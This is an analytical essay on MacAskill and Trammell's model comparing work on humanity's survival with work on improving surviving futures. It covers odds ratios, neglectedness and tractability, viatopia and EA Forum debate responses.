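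This cut-off separates some very similar events. An AI takeover that leaves a future worth 0.0009 lowers S, while one that leaves a future worth 0.0011 lowers F. Permanent hells also lower F, because they are far from 0. MacAskill and Trammell considered replacing the cut-off with the question of whether humans stay in control, but found that boundary too blurry. They think that futures where humans have lost control needn't be worthless, and that some people should try to improve them.

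The model leaves out the interests of everyone alive today. Preventing extinction would save about eight billion people, and MacAskill grants that special obligations to them generally favour work on survival. He and Trammell also admit that we can probably affect survival in later centuries. They expect this to help their case, because work that makes later centuries safer probably resembles work on flourishing more than work on this century's dangers.

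Before putting in any numbers, they conclude that concentrating on S alone is probably a mistake, because out of many possible actions, the one that raises S the most is unlikely to be the one that raises S × F the most. This follows only if some actions change F by a worthwhile amount. If surviving futures were all worth 0.95 whatever we did, the action that raised S the most would also raise S × F the most.

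### A ratio of odds

If we removed every threat to survival this century, S would rise to 1 and the value of the future would rise from S × F to F, a gain of (1 − S)F. If we instead made every surviving future as good as the best feasible one, the gain would be S(1 − F). Dividing the second gain by the first gives the relative scale of the two problems:

S(1 − F) / [(1 − S)F] = [S / (1 − S)] ÷ [F / (1 − F)]

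The right-hand side is the odds of S divided by the odds of F. An S of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and an F of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so the ratio is 4 ÷ (1/9), or 36. MacAskill points out that, on these figures, raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all existential risk.

If S and F are equal, the ratio is 1. If S is 80% and F is 95%, as the all-or-nothing view suggests, the ratio is 4/19, or about 0.2, so survival is about five times as large a problem. People who put survival first because they expect survivors to do very well therefore reason correctly from their estimate of F.

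The next table shows how much value we would gain by closing 1% of the gap between S and 1, or between F and 1.

| S | F | Gain from closing 1% of the gap in S | Gain from closing 1% of the gap in F | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 0.0019 | 0.0004 | 0.2 |
| 65% | 50% | 0.00175 | 0.00325 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.0002 | 0.0072 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.000025 | 0.009025 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.000001 | 0.009801 | 9,801 |

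MacAskill and Trammell think reasonable estimates give ratios from 1.9 to 9,801. (In their table, both gains for an S of 99% are a hundred times too large, but the ratio is right.) They settle on about 100, which is roughly what an S of 92% and an F of 10% would give.

The largest ratios come from comparing equal shares of very unequal gaps. When S is 99% and F is 1%, closing 1% of the gap to 100% raises S by a hundredth of a percentage point and F by almost a whole point. If the same effort could raise either number by one point, the advantage of working on F would be S divided by F, which is 99 in this case and 8 when S is 80% and F is 10%.

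In a footnote, MacAskill suggests that the expected ratio may be higher than your median estimate if you give some weight to extreme ratios. That is true, but F is meant to include our uncertainty already, so we should calculate the ratio once, from the average F, instead of averaging the ratios. Suppose S is 90% and F is equally likely to be 1% or 89%. The ratio is 891 in the first case and about 1.1 in the second, so it averages about 446. But F averages 45%, so raising F to 100% would add 0.495 in expectation, only 11 times the 0.045 we would gain by raising S to 100%.

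How high S is also matters. MacAskill says that an S above 80% seems to be a widely held view, and cites surveys of AI researchers and forecasters. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 existential risk this century implies an S of about 83%. Others are far more pessimistic about AI. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Lower estimates of S shrink the ratio quickly:

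| | F = 5% | F = 10% | F = 30% | F = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 95% | 361 | 171 | 44 | 1 |
| S = 80% | 76 | 36 | 9.3 | 0.2 |
| S = 50% | 19 | 9 | 2.3 | 0.05 |
| S = 10% | 2.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.006 |

If MacAskill is right that F is between 5% and 10%, flourishing is at least nine times as large a problem as survival, even if S is only 50%. But someone who puts S at 10% and F at 30% should think survival is more than three times as large a problem as flourishing.

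### Which worlds get saved

Multiplying S by F assumes that a world we save from catastrophe would be as good as the average surviving world. But a world that needs saving probably has other problems too. Trammell made this argument in 2018, and he and MacAskill illustrate it with two equally likely cases: a well-run world with an F of 19% and a 2% risk of existential catastrophe, and a badly run world with an F of 1% and a 38% risk. The overall risk is 20% and F averages 10%.

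Now suppose you learn that you prevented a catastrophe. The probability that the world is badly run rises to 0.5 × 0.38 / 0.20, or 95%. The expected F of the world you saved is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%, so saving it was worth only about a fifth as much as saving a world with the average F of 10%.

In this example, removing all the risk would add 0.0038 to the expected value of the future. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would add about 0.70, or 185 times as much. The ratio would be 36 if both kinds of world had an F of 10% and a 20% risk.

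However, the example assumes a very strong link between danger and bad government. If the well-run world had a 15% risk and an F of 12%, and the badly run world a 25% risk and an F of 8%, the overall risk would still be 20% and F would still average 10%. The expected F of a saved world would be 9.5%, so the adjustment would hardly matter.

The answer also depends on the danger. An asteroid is as likely to hit a well-run world as a badly run one, so deflecting it saves an average world. In Trammell's original example, people may become steadily more peaceful, or some of their anger may always remain and keep causing wars and mass torture. Preventing nuclear war mostly saves violent worlds, because peaceful ones were unlikely to have such a war. If the violent worlds are bad enough, saving them could do harm.

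How we prevent a catastrophe may also change what the survivors are like. If people are violent, removing their missiles could prevent a war but would leave them just as violent. Making them more cooperative could both prevent the war and improve the future that follows.

MacAskill and Trammell also describe a case in which the worlds saved by preventing an AI takeover would be better than average. Nobody knows how much an AI system could, in principle, achieve with a given amount of computing power. If the limit is very high, AI will become dangerous faster, so takeover is more likely. Each computation could also produce more value, so the future could be more valuable. Preventing a takeover would then tend to save the worlds with the most valuable futures.

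Suppose the limit is equally likely to be low or high. If it is low, the risk of takeover is 10% and the best feasible future is worth 1 unit. If it is high, the risk is 30% and the best feasible future is worth 10 units. Surviving futures achieve a tenth of the maximum in both cases. Removing the risk would add 0.155 units on average, and perfecting the surviving futures would add 3.56, about 23 times as much. If the risk were 20% in both cases, perfecting the surviving futures would add 36 times as much as removing the risk.

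MacAskill and Trammell think the argument about badly run worlds is stronger, because they are unsure how closely the limit on AI's abilities is linked to danger and to value. But they also have no evidence of how closely danger is linked to bad government, and they accept that the matter is debatable.

### If others would settle space

Extinction also destroys less value if another species or aliens would use the resources we leave behind. If another species on Earth later built a civilisation, that would count as surviving in the model, so S is higher than people usually assume.

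Possible aliens lower F. The scale measures the difference that life from Earth makes to the value of the universe, and that difference is smaller if our descendants take over regions that aliens would have used well. Let f be the expected value of our future and f* the value of a best feasible future, both before we consider aliens. Suppose that if we died out, aliens would use a fraction A of the resources we would have used. If both civilisations exist, they split these resources evenly, and on average they use them equally well. On a linear view, MacAskill and Trammell then calculate that

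F = (f − fA/2) / (f* − fA/2)

If f is 0.1, f* is 1 and A is one half, F falls from 10% to 7.7%. With S at 80%, the ratio rises from 36 to 48. The formula subtracts the share we take from the aliens but leaves out the share they keep from us. Subtracting both gives an F of about 6.9% and a ratio of 54, so the conclusion is much the same.

AI takeover is different because a hostile AI might spread through space. If it filled the universe with something worthless, it would displace aliens who might have used the space well, which would be worse than leaving the space empty. Such a takeover would be worth far less than 0, so the model would strangely count it as surviving. To avoid this, MacAskill and Trammell suggest setting the scale's zero at the value of a future in which an AI has filled the universe with something worthless.

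They say that aliens would still lower F on this new scale. That seems wrong if the AI would take as much space from the aliens as we would. The aliens would keep the same territory either way, so they would not affect the comparison. The possibility of aliens therefore weakens the case for preventing an extinction that leaves space empty, but not necessarily the case for preventing an AI takeover.

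### How much effort each aim gets

MacAskill and Trammell compare the value of extra work on each problem by multiplying its scale by two other numbers, *tractability* and *neglectedness*. Tractability is the share of a problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is higher when fewer people already work on the problem, because one more worker is then a larger percentage increase in effort.

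MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival. People neglect survival too, but they don't want to die, so they will probably spend more on preventing catastrophes as the dangers become obvious. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million, based on what people will pay to reduce their own risk. At that rate, if a catastrophe would kill every American, cutting its risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $10,000 to each of them, or more than $3 trillion in total. MacAskill and Trammell don't expect anyone to spend that much, but they think the figure shows how much demand for safety there could be.

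In an online discussion, some readers doubted that the figure shows what people would really pay. Officials use it to choose between small safety measures, and governments spend much more per life on air safety than on preventing disease.

There is much less demand for making sure that people use distant galaxies well, or that a hostile AI, if it kills us all, at least builds a slightly better civilisation. MacAskill and Trammell expect these problems to remain neglected even if people come to see them as urgent. Popular causes can also include neglected problems. For example, many people work to prevent autocracy, but very few work to prevent military coups that use AI.

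In a March 2025 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant objected that almost every political movement tries to improve the future (Tremlett 2025, *Discussion Thread*). Another replied that most movements assume the world will go on working much as it has for the past 50 years, and that few people are thinking about what to do if AI changes it radically.

This reply supports the claim that some problems are neglected, but not the claim that work on flourishing as a whole is neglected. If greater democracy or better education would improve the far future, millions of people are already working on flourishing, even if they don't call it that.

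### Can anyone do it?

MacAskill and Trammell think that if their case fails, it probably fails on tractability. They estimate that flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than survival.

One reason is that the lack of demand also makes progress harder. People may spend more on preventing a pandemic if you just show them that the danger is real. But getting them to care about the rights of digital minds may require changing their values, and people who profit from digital workers may resist.

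Without anyone else's agreement, people can also do more to secure survival than to improve the future. A company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment, build bunkers, or develop ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in the air. Rules for dividing up outer space or protecting digital minds require legislation, and often agreement between countries.

Timing is another problem. Some decisions that affect F may arise only after AI has transformed the world, when far more capable AI systems could work on them, so anything people do about them now might turn out to be irrelevant. A new field might also need years to produce results, and superintelligence could arrive first. MacAskill and Trammell think work in the most neglected areas looks comparatively better if artificial general intelligence is at least three years away.

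To explain their optimism, they first argue that tractability varies less than people think. Suppose each doubling of effort on a typical problem solves another 10% of it. If a problem were ten times less tractable, people would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort, to solve 10% of it. If it were ten times more tractable, a single doubling would solve it. They think few problems are that extreme, unless solving them is impossible in principle or nobody can think of a way to start. So the tractability of most problems that seem tractable at all differs by no more than about a factor of a hundred.

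That may be true of well-defined problems, but raising F from 10% to 100% is a different kind of task, which may require people to solve dozens of problems, including some nobody has noticed. Doubling the effort on rules for space might solve a tenth of that one problem and still close only a tiny part of the gap in F.

MacAskill and Trammell give more weight to what happened in AI safety. A decade ago, they were very sceptical that anyone could do much about AI takeover, and there were very few places to work or donate. Researchers then worked out which approaches looked promising and founded organisations that could put more money and staff to use, and there are now dozens of good ones. MacAskill and Trammell expect that similar work could make flourishing more tractable. People could begin with small versions of the later problems, such as who may mine asteroids or what values to give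 current AI systems.

The history of AI safety shows that a tiny field can grow, but it doesn't show how much the field has reduced the risk of takeover. Work on preventing astronomical suffering, which counts as improving F in the model, is a less encouraging precedent because its researchers have found little that reliably helps.

If the ratio of scale is 36, extra effort on flourishing does at least as much good as the same effort on survival if it closes at least a thirty-sixth as large a share of its gap. Suppose another $1 billion would remove 1% of existential risk, raising S from 80% to 80.2%. Spending it on flourishing instead would do as much good if it raised F from 10% to 10.025%.

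It would be very hard to know whether a project had achieved even that. Nobody can directly observe a small fall in existential risk either, but people working on pandemics can at least count masks and measure how quickly laboratories detect a new virus. It is less clear what to measure after, say, a campaign for better rules in space.

Multiplying MacAskill and Trammell's estimates gives a stronger result than the one they state. If flourishing is 100 times larger in scale than survival, 10 to 100 times more neglected, and 10 to 100 times less tractable, one more worker would do 10 to 1,000 times as much good on flourishing as on survival. They conclude only that flourishing is at least in the same ballpark of priority, presumably because they trust their tractability estimate least. Flourishing would have to be 1,000 to 10,000 times less tractable for an extra worker to do equal good on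 either problem.

MacAskill and Trammell's figures also suggest how the world should divide its effort. If every doubling of effort solves the same share of a problem, the ideal effort on each problem is proportional to its scale times its tractability. If flourishing has 100 times the scale of survival but is 10 to 100 times less tractable, the world should put between one and ten times as much effort into flourishing as into survival. The advantage of working on flourishing would therefore shrink as more people worked on it, and they recommend working on both. They expect that personal skills will often determine which one an individual should choose for a career.

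### Agreeing on more than survival

People can agree to survive more easily than they can agree on what to do afterwards. One reader of *Beyond Existential Risk* argued that the United States, China and Russia might all agree not to end the world, but would struggle to agree on any decision that locked in particular values, or even on a procedure for choosing those values. The reader worried that giving up maxipok would make drastic unilateral action more tempting.

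Tremlett was uncomfortable doing more than making sure that a future exists, because he thought that visions of the future he would have accepted a century ago would probably seem bad to him today. He added that most moral frameworks recommend reducing extinction risk, and that he hadn't seen such wide support for any other way of shaping the future.

These are good reasons not to impose a detailed utopia. But leaving the future alone doesn't keep it open if someone else is about to lock in their own vision. A person who distrusts all such visions, including their own, has a reason to stop anyone from making one permanent.

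MacAskill proposes aiming for *viatopia*, which his Forethought essay *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026) defines as a halfway stage, a society well placed to reach a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. In an earlier essay, he suggested that existential risk in a viatopia would be very low, many moral views could flourish, many futures would still be possible, and people would reflect carefully before making major decisions. We could therefore work towards a viatopia without knowing what the best future looks like.

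Cotton-Barratt had proposed a similar aim in *Beyond Maxipok* in 2024. He argued that we can rarely make specific plans more than about 20 years ahead, or predict anything useful more than about a thousand years ahead. To have a predictable effect beyond that, we need to influence whether the world enters a lasting state. Extinction is one such state, and good reflective governance could be another, because people who make decisions well would take care to leave their successors at least as able to decide well.

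Cotton-Barratt warned against committing to a particular version yet, because nobody knows everything that good reflection requires. A thoughtful dictatorship that had overlooked something valuable could be just as stable, and could reflect forever without noticing its mistake. He was more worried about leaving out something essential than about including too much, since good reflection could later discard anything unnecessary. For now, he recommended making society more truthful and cooperative, and studying what good reflective governance would involve.

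Both proposals reduce the danger of imposing one vision, but somebody still has to decide which institutions count as reflective and whose views they include. People who disagree about the best future may disagree about that too. They may find it easier to agree to delay permanent decisions, since each side can hope to win the argument later, but a side that expects to lose influence will want to make those decisions now.

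### What to work on

Cotton-Barratt had also asked for practical guidance on finding actions better than those maxipok recommends. Besides treaties that expire unless countries renew them and a temporary ban on claiming space, *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests spreading power among the institutions that will govern advanced AI, so that no single country or company dominates. It suggests encouraging wide moral discussion before any permanent decisions and trying to put humble, morally motivated people in charge of designing lasting institutions.

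MacAskill and Assadi propose that longtermists work on *grand challenges*, meaning problems whose outcome could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Many of these aren't mainly about existential risk. If S is 80% and F is 10%, the expected value is 0.08, and 0.1% of that is 0.00008. A challenge would meet this standard if its outcome could raise S by at least 0.08 percentage points or F by at least 0.01 percentage points.

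This threshold is the same for survival and flourishing, but it is based only on what is at stake. A problem could pass it even if nobody knew how to solve it. Working out which actions would do the most good also requires estimating how much difference an extra person could make to each problem.

Some projects serve both aims. Preventing an AI takeover could prevent both human extinction and a future in which humans survive but have no say. Suppose a project raises S from 80% to 81% and F from 10% to 10.5%. The value of the future rises from 0.08 to 0.08505. The rise in S alone would have added only 0.001, so the project does most of its good by improving F, even if its supporters think of it as work on survival.

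Other projects help one aim and harm the other. If a world government raised S from 80% to 81% but lowered F from 10% to 9.8%, the value of the future would fall slightly, from 0.08 to 0.0794. A project's small effect on F can therefore matter more than its intended effect on survival.

The overlap made the March 2025 debate hard to interpret. The organisers asked whether, at the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of "our" extinction than to improve the futures in which we survive. They defined "our" to cover all intelligent life that originates on Earth, including AI. On that definition, an AI that killed every human and built its own civilisation would not have caused "our" extinction.

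In the comments that Tremlett collected, Cotton-Barratt said that existential risk from AI deserved the most attention. But he voted against giving priority to extinction. Under the definition used in the vote, "we" could survive even if all the humans died, so he thought that reducing AI risk would almost entirely improve futures in which "we" survive. William Kiely disliked the definition, ignored it, and voted the other way. So two people who agreed that preventing an AI takeover was the top priority could have voted on opposite sides.

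Several voters who favoured work on preventing extinction said they did so because they doubted that anyone could improve how well the future goes if humanity survives. One thought that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Another accepted that going from 98% to 99% of the possible value is worth as much as going from 0% to 1%, but thought that extinction was one of the few things with predictable effects on the far future. On the other side, one voter suspected that improving the future was not much less tractable than preventing extinction, and suggested work on political processes for digital minds and on democratic institutions in an age of AI.

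A post from the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* argued that work which both improves the future and makes survival more likely seems to offer more leverage than work which only improves the future. Another contributor argued that few projects clearly serve only one of these aims, and that the debate might do harm because publicly weighing extinction against other losses could alienate people who would otherwise support work on existential risk.

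A fixed budget makes the choice harder to avoid. A foundation that can fund either ultraviolet lamps or research on the rights of digital minds has to decide which would do more good, and the lamps do little for digital minds. Someone choosing how to make AI safe faces a similar choice, since a method that keeps AI under control may also determine who controls it.
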